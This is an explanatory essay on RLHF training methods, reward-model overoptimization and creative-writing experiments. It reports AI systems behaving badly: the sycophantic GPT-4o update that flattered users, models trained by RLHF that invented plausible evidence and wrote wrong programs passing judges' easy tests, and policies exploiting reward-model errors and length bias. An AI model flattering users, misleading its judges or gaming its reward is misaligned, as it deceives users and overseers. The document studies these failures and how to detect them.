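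Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the most stable method and the easiest to inspect, because a person can read the selected answers before the model trains on them. Any team that can run supervised fine-tuning can use it, and only one model has to be loaded at a time. In the RAFT experiments it took 5 to 7 hours, compared with almost 9 for the fastest PPO run. DPO is nearly as simple and also learns from the rejected answers, but it can fail without obvious signs if the answer pairs become outdated. PPO and GRPO adjust to the policy's current mistakes at every step, which is a major advantage when the reward is reliable, but they have more settings to get wrong and exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

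The published measurements don't show which method gives the best answers. In each of the four comparisons below, the researchers who proposed the new method also tuned the old one. RAFT beat PPO in the RAFT paper, J-BOND beat REINFORCE in the BOND paper, and GOPO beat GRPO in the GOPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

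A small team training a model to write poems would do well to start with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, read the selected poems, and then reuse the same candidates as pairs for DPO. GRPO is worth the extra effort once there is evidence that the reward model can pick out the poems people like from the policy's latest outputs.

### What disclosed models use

In practice, developers combine the methods. *Olmo 3* gives scores after every stage, which few reports do. The 32-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with an extended version of GRPO on tasks where the reward is mostly checkable. The team later ran the last stage three times as long and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

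| Test | Supervised | After DPO | After RL | Longer RL (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers compared by a model judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO raised the chat score by more than nine points, but reinforcement learning then erased the whole gain, while mathematics and instruction-following kept improving. The chat score usually varies by only about a point between runs, so the drop is real. It isn't inevitable, since the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose at every stage, from 43.9 to 50.6 to 52.1. Still, a team that cares about style should measure it after each stage, because later training can undo gains from DPO. Running DPO first still helped, because reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly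 after supervised fine-tuning.

The number of candidates per prompt varies widely. Llama 3 used 10 to 30 for selection, and DeepSeekMath used 64 for GRPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, applied the same three kinds of training to Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model with its own settings, using groups of 8 at a temperature of 1. The GOPO experiments also used groups of 8. Large groups can be justified in mathematics, because perhaps one attempt in fifty at a hard problem is right and a program can check them all with little computation. Poems are scored by a reward model, so each extra candidate adds another chance of a scoring error.

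Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is scored differently during reinforcement learning depending on the type of task. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the technical report, answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems either pass or fail. For creative writing and other subjective work, the model judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs. *Kimi K2*, a summary of the same report, adds that the judging side of the model first went through supervised fine-tuning on preference data, and that it ranks all the answers to a prompt against several rubrics, some written by human annotators. Kimi's page about the model also describes simulated sessions in which K2 uses software tools. A language model grades each session against a rubric and keeps only the good ones for training.

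## Running further rounds and catching what goes wrong

As training changes the policy, the reward model's comparisons go out of date, so one round is seldom enough.

Bai and colleagues noticed this in their own reward models, which became less reliable as the scores rose. They blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the training data, and their remedy was to run the whole process again:

1. Train the best policy the current reward model allows.
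2. Have crowdworkers compare that policy's answers.
3. Add the new comparisons to the old ones and train new reward models on the mixture.
4. Train new policies on the new scores, then go back to step 2.

In the poem example, fresh comparisons let the judges spend more of their time on the distinction that matters most for further progress, between the two best poems, B and D. In the first round, only 9% of the pairs with two different poems compare B with D. If the model learns to imitate its best-of-four winners perfectly, that share rises to 61% in the next round.

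### What further rounds gained

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy Bai and colleagues trained over repeated rounds to the one trained on a single batch of comparisons. The first policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran the comparison with equal-sized datasets described earlier, and the repeated rounds did better there too. Bai and colleagues reported only the result of the whole series, so we don't know how much each round contributed.

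Meta trained Llama 2 in five rounds, but neither Meta nor Anthropic released everything needed to repeat their work. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) therefore set out a recipe for repeated rounds of DPO with open models. It also attributes the benefit of further rounds to new samples exploring more of the possible answers, which leaves fewer that are unfamiliar to the reward model.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to do without fresh human comparisons, which are expensive. In their method, the policy writes a group of answers to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. A second output of the reward model predicts the average score for that prompt. The method treats answers that score well above the prediction as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and drops the rest. The reward model trains on these examples, and then the policy trains on the new scores. Both models change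 at every step, so there are no separate rounds to compare.

The new method raised the reward model's average accuracy from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on a fixed set of comparisons reached 76.4%, and the new method with the policy frozen reached 76.5%, so answers from a changing policy accounted for a good part of the improvement.

Ordinary GRPO with the original reward model lowered the policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 31.9% to 30.2%. A fresh policy trained with the improved reward model reached 33.9%, two points above where it started. A language model judged these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would give stronger evidence.

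I doubt this can replace human comparisons for long. The reward model selects which answers are good examples, so if it overrates sad poems, it will train itself on sad poems. The method can sharpen what the reward model has already learned about people's preferences, but it adds no new information about them.

### Checking that a round helped

The basic check is to have the old and new models answer prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model trained on, and have judges choose between the answers without knowing which model wrote which. Small tests are unreliable. If the two models are equally good, the new one could easily win anywhere from 40 to 60 of 100 comparisons by chance. The range narrows to 45% to 55% with 400 comparisons, and 47% to 53% with 1,000. Some comparisons should be against a much older version, because preferences can be circular and a series of narrow wins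 need not add up to a large one.

Lambert's control, a second copy of the model trained on candidates picked at random, helps show whether the way candidates were selected caused the improvement. Suppose judges prefer the new model to the old one 60% of the time, and the control to the old one 57% of the time. Most of the gain then came from something the two runs shared, such as extra training on that kind of prompt.

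The team should also save copies of the policy as it drifts and compare each one's reward with human verdicts. If the reward model's scores are calibrated, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted win rate. If the predicted win rate is 80% but human judges give 65%, part of the reward doesn't reflect what people prefer. The team should treat a growing difference between the two rates as a warning, and go back to an earlier copy if the human win rate falls. In Bai and colleagues' project, the policies improved during training, but crowdworkers' preferences didn't match the reward model's predictions.

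An overall average can hide two opposite problems. When Bai and colleagues separated harmful requests from ordinary ones, the policy's scores on harmful requests were already at the top of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still well inside that range. Training had pushed the policy too far toward avoiding harm and not far enough toward being useful, which explains why it kept recommending therapy. Raising the share of ordinary prompts partly fixed this.

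### Measuring overoptimization

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF the target is the reward model's score, and overoptimization means raising that score until real quality stalls or falls.

Plotting this properly takes far more human judgements than most teams can buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and measured the gold score at every stage.

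The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small reward model's own score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at the start, and β how strongly the reward model's faults pull it down. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

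| n | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is flat, so a team that stops somewhat early loses very little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

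Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

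Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Their conclusion about KL is a reason for caution about results such as J-BOND's higher scores "at the same drift" as REINFORCE.

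The widely used KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the scores explains part of the lost quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance, then half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. The other half comes from picking answers whose noise happened to raise their scores. With normally distributed noise, however, true quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score.

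Quality falls only if something else goes wrong, and Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the training data. Suppose longer answers were always better among those the judges compared. The reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and training would then produce answers longer than any the judges saw.

Fresh comparisons help with this second problem. If a team splits the same total distance d into k rounds and retrains the reward model each time, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of

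β × d × log k.

Every doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one round to two should help as much as going from four to eight. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. More rounds also shouldn't reduce the effect of ordinary noise, because they leave α unchanged.

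Training without a reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

### Karpathy's objection

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy criticizes RLHF as a whole for its weak reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, trained on games it actually won or lost. Karpathy imagines training it by RLHF instead. People would look at pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better, a reward model would imitate their choices, and the program would aim for positions with high scores. He expects poor results because the positions people like aren't necessarily the ones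 most likely to win, and because the program would soon find strange positions that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

Limited optimisation still helps, and Karpathy agrees. He considers RLHF worthwhile for assistants because judging an answer is easier than writing one, so long as training stops before the policy learns to exploit the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' curves, the gold score rises before it falls, which supports both the benefit and the need to stop early. Human judges also preferred InstructGPT and the selected WebGPT answers.

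Karpathy's argument is about how far training can improve a model. AlphaGo could keep improving as long as someone paid for the computers, because winning was always the right goal, whereas a model that writes poems can improve only while its reward model is reliable. After that, someone has to collect more comparisons.

### When more candidates make best-of-n worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the decline with large n isn't just an accident of particular reward models. Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on the language model's own answers (its root mean square). Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a better policy's average true reward by at most

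C/n + ε√n.

C measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the language model gives them. For a policy that always writes poem D, which the model writes 10% of the time, C is 10. As in Sriraman and Block's bound on the win rate, quadrupling n cuts the first term to a quarter but doubles the second.

They also prove that, for any reasonably large n, some combinations of language model, reward model and true reward make best-of-n lose about as much as the second term. Even with the ideal n, the guaranteed bound on its shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Cutting the error to an eighth cuts that bound only to a quarter, whereas with the best possible method it would fall to an eighth.

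Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, reaches that better rate. It aims for the policy

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the chances add up to 1 and β again sets the amount of caution. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, while the usual KL-penalised update multiplies by e^(score/β). With β = 1, λ is −0.4 for the four poems, and the chances come to 16% for A, 42% for B, 18% for C and 24% for D.

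The difference appears when the reward model badly overrates an answer. Suppose the language model writes a certain nonsense answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model gives it a score of 10. The KL-penalised update with β = 1 would raise the probability of that answer to 91%. Best-of-64 would return it 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time. The pessimistic policy would return it 1% of the time, however many candidates the software draws.

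The software can do this without training. It first estimates λ from a batch of candidates. It then goes through candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems from GSM8K with Phi-3-mini, a small language model, and four reward models. These are the changes in accuracy compared with a single answer:

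| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model and made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours pessimism, since Huang and colleagues picked the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192. Many of the differences in their wider set of tests were not statistically significant. They suspect that tasks with a right answer suit best-of-n unusually well, and expect pessimism to help more where quality comes in degrees. Poems would be an example, but the main tests didn't include any.

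### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, gave a simple explanation for the same decline. Best-of-n gives a right answer only if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. This depends mostly on the two groups' average scores when there are few candidates, but on their top scores when there are many. The group whose scores are more spread out then has the higher top score.

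So if correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls. For bell-shaped scores, the turning point is roughly at

n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ),

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose correct answers average one point higher and have a spread of 1:

| Spread of the incorrect answers' scores | Approximate turning point |
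|---|---|
| 1.2 | 268,000 candidates |
| 1.3 | 259 |
| 1.4 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

A reward model that is safe with any practical number of candidates may differ only slightly in spread from one that goes wrong at two dozen. Pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the difference, because a pair seldom contains an extreme score.

Yano and colleagues tested the idea with six leading reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, each with 10,000 stored answers. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This pattern appeared often enough to suggest that the decline is a common risk.

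They also turned the formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. After at least 32 candidates, the software fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the curve centred on higher scores as the correct answers. It stops sampling if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. In tests with a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy fell, and used many fewer samples. It did not improve accuracy on datasets where accuracy rose steadily.

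The rule works only when answers are either right or wrong. Poem scores probably don't divide that way, so a poetry team would do better to have people judge the winners at n = 4, 16 and 64 and stop raising n once their preference levels off.

### Length and formatting

Besides exploiting a reward model's mistakes, a policy can learn the judges' biases. A bias towards length is the easiest to spot. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies in their other experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

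Results from Wang and colleagues show how much response length can distort a measurement. Ordinary GRPO raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.4% to 24.4% on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judges responses to chat prompts. After correcting for length, the win rate rose only from 15.4% to 16.3%. With the improved reward model, the corrected figure reached 20.2%.

Penalising length during training doesn't cure overoptimization, because the model can still exploit other shortcuts. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the win rate at a given drift from the reference model, but the win rate still declined as training went on, perhaps even more than before. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, and so did models that had to stay close to the reference model. A model seems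 to learn to rely on length when it has little room to learn anything subtler.

Formatting may also sway the judges. If a new model uses twice as many headings and bullet points as the old one, the team can strip the formatting from both models' answers and have judges compare them again. A drop in win rate from 65% to 52% would mean that most of the new model's advantage came from formatting. Better reward models can help a little. Wang and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 80.0% to 82.3% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style and subtle differences in content mislead a reward model.

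### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and restored an earlier version.

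OpenAI first explained the problem on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted passages from the longer account in May, in which OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

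A small example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose a user submits a poor poem. The main reward scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering reply two points higher. With these scores fixed, the reply with the higher total depends on how much weight the ratings get. If they make up a quarter of the total, the honest reply leads by a quarter of a point. At a third the two replies tie, and at a half the flattering reply leads by half a point.

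*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, describes how OpenAI's tests before release missed the fault. Nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy, though some found the model slightly "off". Trials with users looked positive, and OpenAI went ahead despite these doubts. But those trials measured much the same thing as the new reward, and a model that flatters users will do well when those users judge it.

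A team can test for flattery by submitting the same poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model praises the poem more warmly when it is presented as the user's, it is responding to the user rather than the poem. The preference comparisons should then come from people who have no stake in the answer. OpenAI first responded by withdrawing the update, which removed the new behaviour but did not reveal how much each change had contributed to it.

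### Answers that convince without being correct

An outsider can at least see flattery, but an answer whose faults the judges can't find is harder to deal with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such answers more common.

The researchers used PPO to train models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. For this task they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of the task itself and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. In the second, the model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests, because people checking a program tend to write a few simple tests themselves.

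Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged work the models had produced before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
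| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments consistent, while the untrained ones sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

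Problems in the training code weaken this apparently strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training program cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only reward arguments that sounded good, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

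Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model after giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text had mattered a great deal. Wen told them that the limit on the reward models' information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction.

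The critique is limited because it reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. It found a less damaging flaw in the programming task, where text was cut off in roughly a third of the problems. It also accepts that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and questions only whether this experiment measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

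I find the critique convincing for the questions but less so for the programs. A model rewarded for passing the two easiest tests can ignore the difficult cases, and people who write only easy tests won't notice. The remedy in both tasks is to give whoever assigns the reward enough information to check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

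To detect this fault, a team can have experts recheck, without a time limit, a sample of the answers that ordinary judges approved. If the share of wrong answers in the sample rises from one round to the next, the policy is getting better at persuading judges, not at the task. Software that reads a model's internal activity can't yet replace this check. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

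### Loss of variety

Every round favours some answers over others, so the range of answers tends to shrink. Bai and colleagues found this in their trained models, which almost stopped using some ordinary phrases. The trained models were less than a tenth as likely as untrained ones to continue an opening such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. In a different test, the gender biases of their large trained models closely resembled those of ordinary language models at a lower temperature.

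A slight preference among judges for familiar text would produce just this effect. Suppose the score of each answer includes a bonus of a × log π_ref(y), which is larger for answers the reference model already finds likely. Putting that into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β) × e^(r(y)/β).

Raising every probability to a power greater than 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the four poems were equally good and a equalled β, poem A would rise from 40% to 53% and D would fall from 10% to 3%, exactly as at a temperature of 0.5, even if the judges did not dislike D. A stronger KL penalty weakens this effect. With β four times as large as a, D falls only to 8%. But the stronger penalty also weakens the influence of real differences in quality.

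Even judges without this bias reduce variety if the team keeps imitating the winners. These are the results when the four-poem model learns its best-of-four winners perfectly in each round:

| Rounds completed | Chance that two candidates differ | Batches of four with only one poem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 4% |
| 1 | 59% | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 44% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

After two rounds, the judges have nothing to compare in nearly half the batches. After three, the team would be paying them to choose between copies of D, and GRPO would stall too. The model might also have stopped writing a better poem that it used to produce occasionally, before any judge saw it.

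A real model won't repeat a poem word for word, so the first sign is usually a rise in ties and in disagreement between judges. The team can also keep a fixed set of prompts, sample several answers to each after every round, and count how many differ in substance. They can't detect the problem from the reward, because a model that always writes D has the highest average score.

Sampling from several versions of the model at once, as Bai and colleagues did, partly solves the problem. In the four-poem example, taking two candidates from the starting model and two from the model after its second round cuts the share of single-poem batches from 44% to 1%. Raising the sampling temperature also helps, as Meta found with Llama 2, until the candidates start to contain mistakes.

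Mixing in candidates from other models, which gave Li and Khashabi a small overall gain, can supply answers that the policy no longer writes or never wrote. But judges then spend some of their time on comparisons that are no longer useful for training the current policy.

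## Trials with poems and other creative writing

The paperclip poems are fictional, but people have tried the same method on real poems, stories and tunes. One of the first attempts took three months and failed.

### Branwen's tunes and abandoned poems

In September 2019, OpenAI released the code that Ziegler and colleagues had used to train GPT-2 on human choices. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, used it to try to improve the poems and music that a small GPT-2 model generated, and described the project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*.

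The poetry part lasted only a few rounds. Most of the poems imitated modern free verse, which has no metre or rhyme to check, so Branwen had to judge them by their meaning, which was slow. Each poem also had different faults, and Branwen doubted that a reward model could learn so many from pairwise comparisons. The write-up reprints a few good poems but includes no test of whether training improved the poetry.

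Tunes seemed more promising because their most common fault was simple repetition. The model wrote folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music with letters and numbers. Branwen listened to about ten seconds of each tune in a pair and picked the better one. Between November 2019 and January 2020, this produced 7,429 comparisons over 23 rounds and took more than 40 hours.

In a final blind test, Branwen preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs, or 44% (the write-up gives 46%). If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine, so the training may have made no difference. Branwen was the only judge in both the training and the test, so the model did not learn even one person's taste.

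Training often ended with the model repeating a single note or phrase, like the "The the the" that Karpathy later warned about. The reward model didn't reliably give this repetition low scores. Restoring the original, stronger KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, but training stayed stable for a long time before it suddenly happened.

Some early music runs failed because OpenAI's code gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop near the right place. The rule was meant to ensure that judges saw complete sentences, but ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so nearly every tune scored −1 regardless of how it sounded.

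Branwen suspects the main problem was too few comparisons, since Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 for summaries. But they changed the style of book passages with 5,000, so the number may not be the whole explanation. Their judges compared continuations of the same passage, while Branwen compared unrelated tunes. Two unrelated tunes differ in so many ways that a choice between them shows little about any one difference. Branwen likens using a shared opening to using identical twins in an experiment, which then needs far fewer subjects to get the same answer.

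A third possible cause is the script that marked broken tunes as losers. It produced 71% of the final 25,508 verdicts, so the reward model may have learned to recognise invalid notation instead of good music.

### What a program can check

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Leveraging Human Preferences to Master Poetry*, Pardinas, Huang and Vazquez investigated whether a reward model could learn to judge the quality of haiku from human feedback, and whether reinforcement learning with that reward could improve a model's haiku. They wanted to fix the faults that remained after supervised fine-tuning. Some haiku were toxic, off-topic or incoherent, and some had the wrong number of syllables, which is the only one of these faults that a syllable counter can detect.

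Lambert suggests building the training pair for the goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g" by prompting a model once with that rule and once without it. The poem written under the rule becomes the chosen answer, and the other becomes the rejected one. Both go into the data under the prompt that includes the rule, because otherwise the model would learn to start sentences with "g" even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

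In Lambert's example, the poem GPT-4.5 wrote under the rule begins "Golden swimmer, circling slow", and Lambert thinks it is also the better poem. The labels would have been the same even if the poem that ignored the rule had been the better one.

Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* includes two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Both are short and on topic, as the prompt asked, so only taste can decide between them. One rhymes throughout and ends with an ocean growing in the goldfish's heart. The other rhymes only in places and jokes about a three-second memory.

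### Combining the two kinds of reward

Many writing requests need to be judged both on the quality of the writing and on whether it follows the instructions. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and use no more than 15 words. One slogan follows the rules and gets 8.9 for its writing, while another breaks them and gets 9.0. A reward model that scores only the writing would rank the second slogan higher, even though the customer can't use it.

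Liao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a reward model for writing quality on 200,000 human comparisons. A second model turns the request into a checklist and passes an answer only if it meets every item. This checker is a prompted language model, so it can make mistakes that a syllable counter wouldn't.

The obvious way to combine the two is to average them, but a beautifully written answer that breaks a rule can then still score above its group's average, and GRPO would make it more likely. RLMR takes enough off the rule-breakers' scores to put all of them below the average. The smallest sufficient penalty is

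penalty = (n × (m + γ) − S) / (n − k),

where n is the number of answers in the group, k is how many of them break a rule, m is the highest score among those k, S is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the average the best rule-breaker should end up.

In the paper's example, three answers have scores adding up to 19, and the only one that breaks the rules scores 8, above the average of 6.3. With γ = 1, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4. This lowers that answer's score to 4 and the average to 5, so GRPO now makes the answer less likely.

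If every answer in a group breaks a rule, n − k is zero and no penalty can work, because it would lower the average as much as the scores. RLMR discards such groups and samples answers to other prompts. If only one answer follows the rules, it always scores above the average, however dull it is. On prompts with difficult rules, the method may therefore teach a model mostly to follow the rules.

The results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model show what each reward does alone:

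| Reward | Win rate on WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rules only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions. WriteEval tests Chinese writing. In WriteEval, Claude Opus 4 compares each answer with the one experts picked as the best of six strong models' answers, so all the win rates are low.

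Training on writing quality alone produced the highest reward scores but also the longest answers, which grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. In one case, a doctor wanted a reply to a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply had to open with a given sentence. The model trained only for writing quality wrote a warm, professional letter but left that sentence out.

People also compared the trained models on 200 prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons against the model trained only on writing quality and 33.5% against the model trained on the average. The abstract gives a win rate of 72.75% in comparisons by experts. That equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be correct only if ties count as half a win and RLMR never lost. The human results therefore support RLMR less strongly than the abstract implies.

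### Readers' taste and the rhyming quatrain

A reward for writing quality can't be more reliable than the judgments it is based on, and readers of poetry disagree about what is good. VIVE POST-WAVE's *AI Poetry vs. Humans* (2024) describes a study by Porter and Machery of the University of Pittsburgh, in which readers without special training compared AI poems with poems by famous poets. Most couldn't tell which were which, and they often preferred the AI's.

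One explanation is that ordinary readers and experts want different things. *What genre of writing is AI generated poetry* (2024), a blog post from the same month, argues that the poems experts admire subvert language and defy expectations, often confusingly, and that few people read them. A poem that is clear on first reading has an advantage when the judge has only half a minute to choose, as people who judge for RLHF usually do.

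If judges prefer familiar writing, trained models should tend to produce it. Walsh and Preus (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 5,700 poems on some 40 subjects, in 24 forms and styles, and compared them with about 3,700 human poems. The models tended strongly towards rhyme, iambic metre and quatrains (four-line stanzas). Lambert's four goldfish poems fit this pattern. None of the prompts asked for rhyme, but all four poems rhyme at least in places, and both of GPT-4.5's end by rhyming "roam" with "home".

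RLHF could turn a mild preference into a habit like this. Suppose half of a model's poems rhyme before training, and judges choose a rhyming poem over an equally good unrhymed one 60% of the time. The rhyming poem's score should then be ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher. The best policy would rhyme 60% of the time with a KL penalty of weight β = 1, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

But the habit of rhyming may have other causes. Before any training on choices, Branwen's model wrote mostly free verse because the collection it learned from contained a lot of free verse. A chatbot's rhymes could likewise come from verse on the web or from the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning. Walsh and Preus compared finished chatbots with human poets, so their results can't separate these causes. A developer could test whether RLHF increases rhyming by giving the same prompts to a model before and after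 RLHF and counting the rhymes.

Developers can offset the influence of average taste by rewarding other qualities directly. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds separate signals for novelty, diversity and surprise to the training objective, alongside quality. It uses more than 200,000 human-written responses and ratings. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each signal, because a bad poem can also be surprising.

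Experts can also guide a model's writing through prompts, without changing its parameters. In a seven-month poetry workshop reported in February 2026, experts repeatedly gave a language model feedback on its poems this way. The model developed a distinctive style and chose a pen name, and a commercial publisher later released a collection of its poems.

Fifty humanities students and graduates then each read three of the model's poems and three by well-known poets, without being told who had written them. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human, so they were close to guessing. With only 150 judgements on each kind of poem, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. It also didn't measure which poems readers liked, so it can't confirm or contradict the preference that Porter and Machery found.

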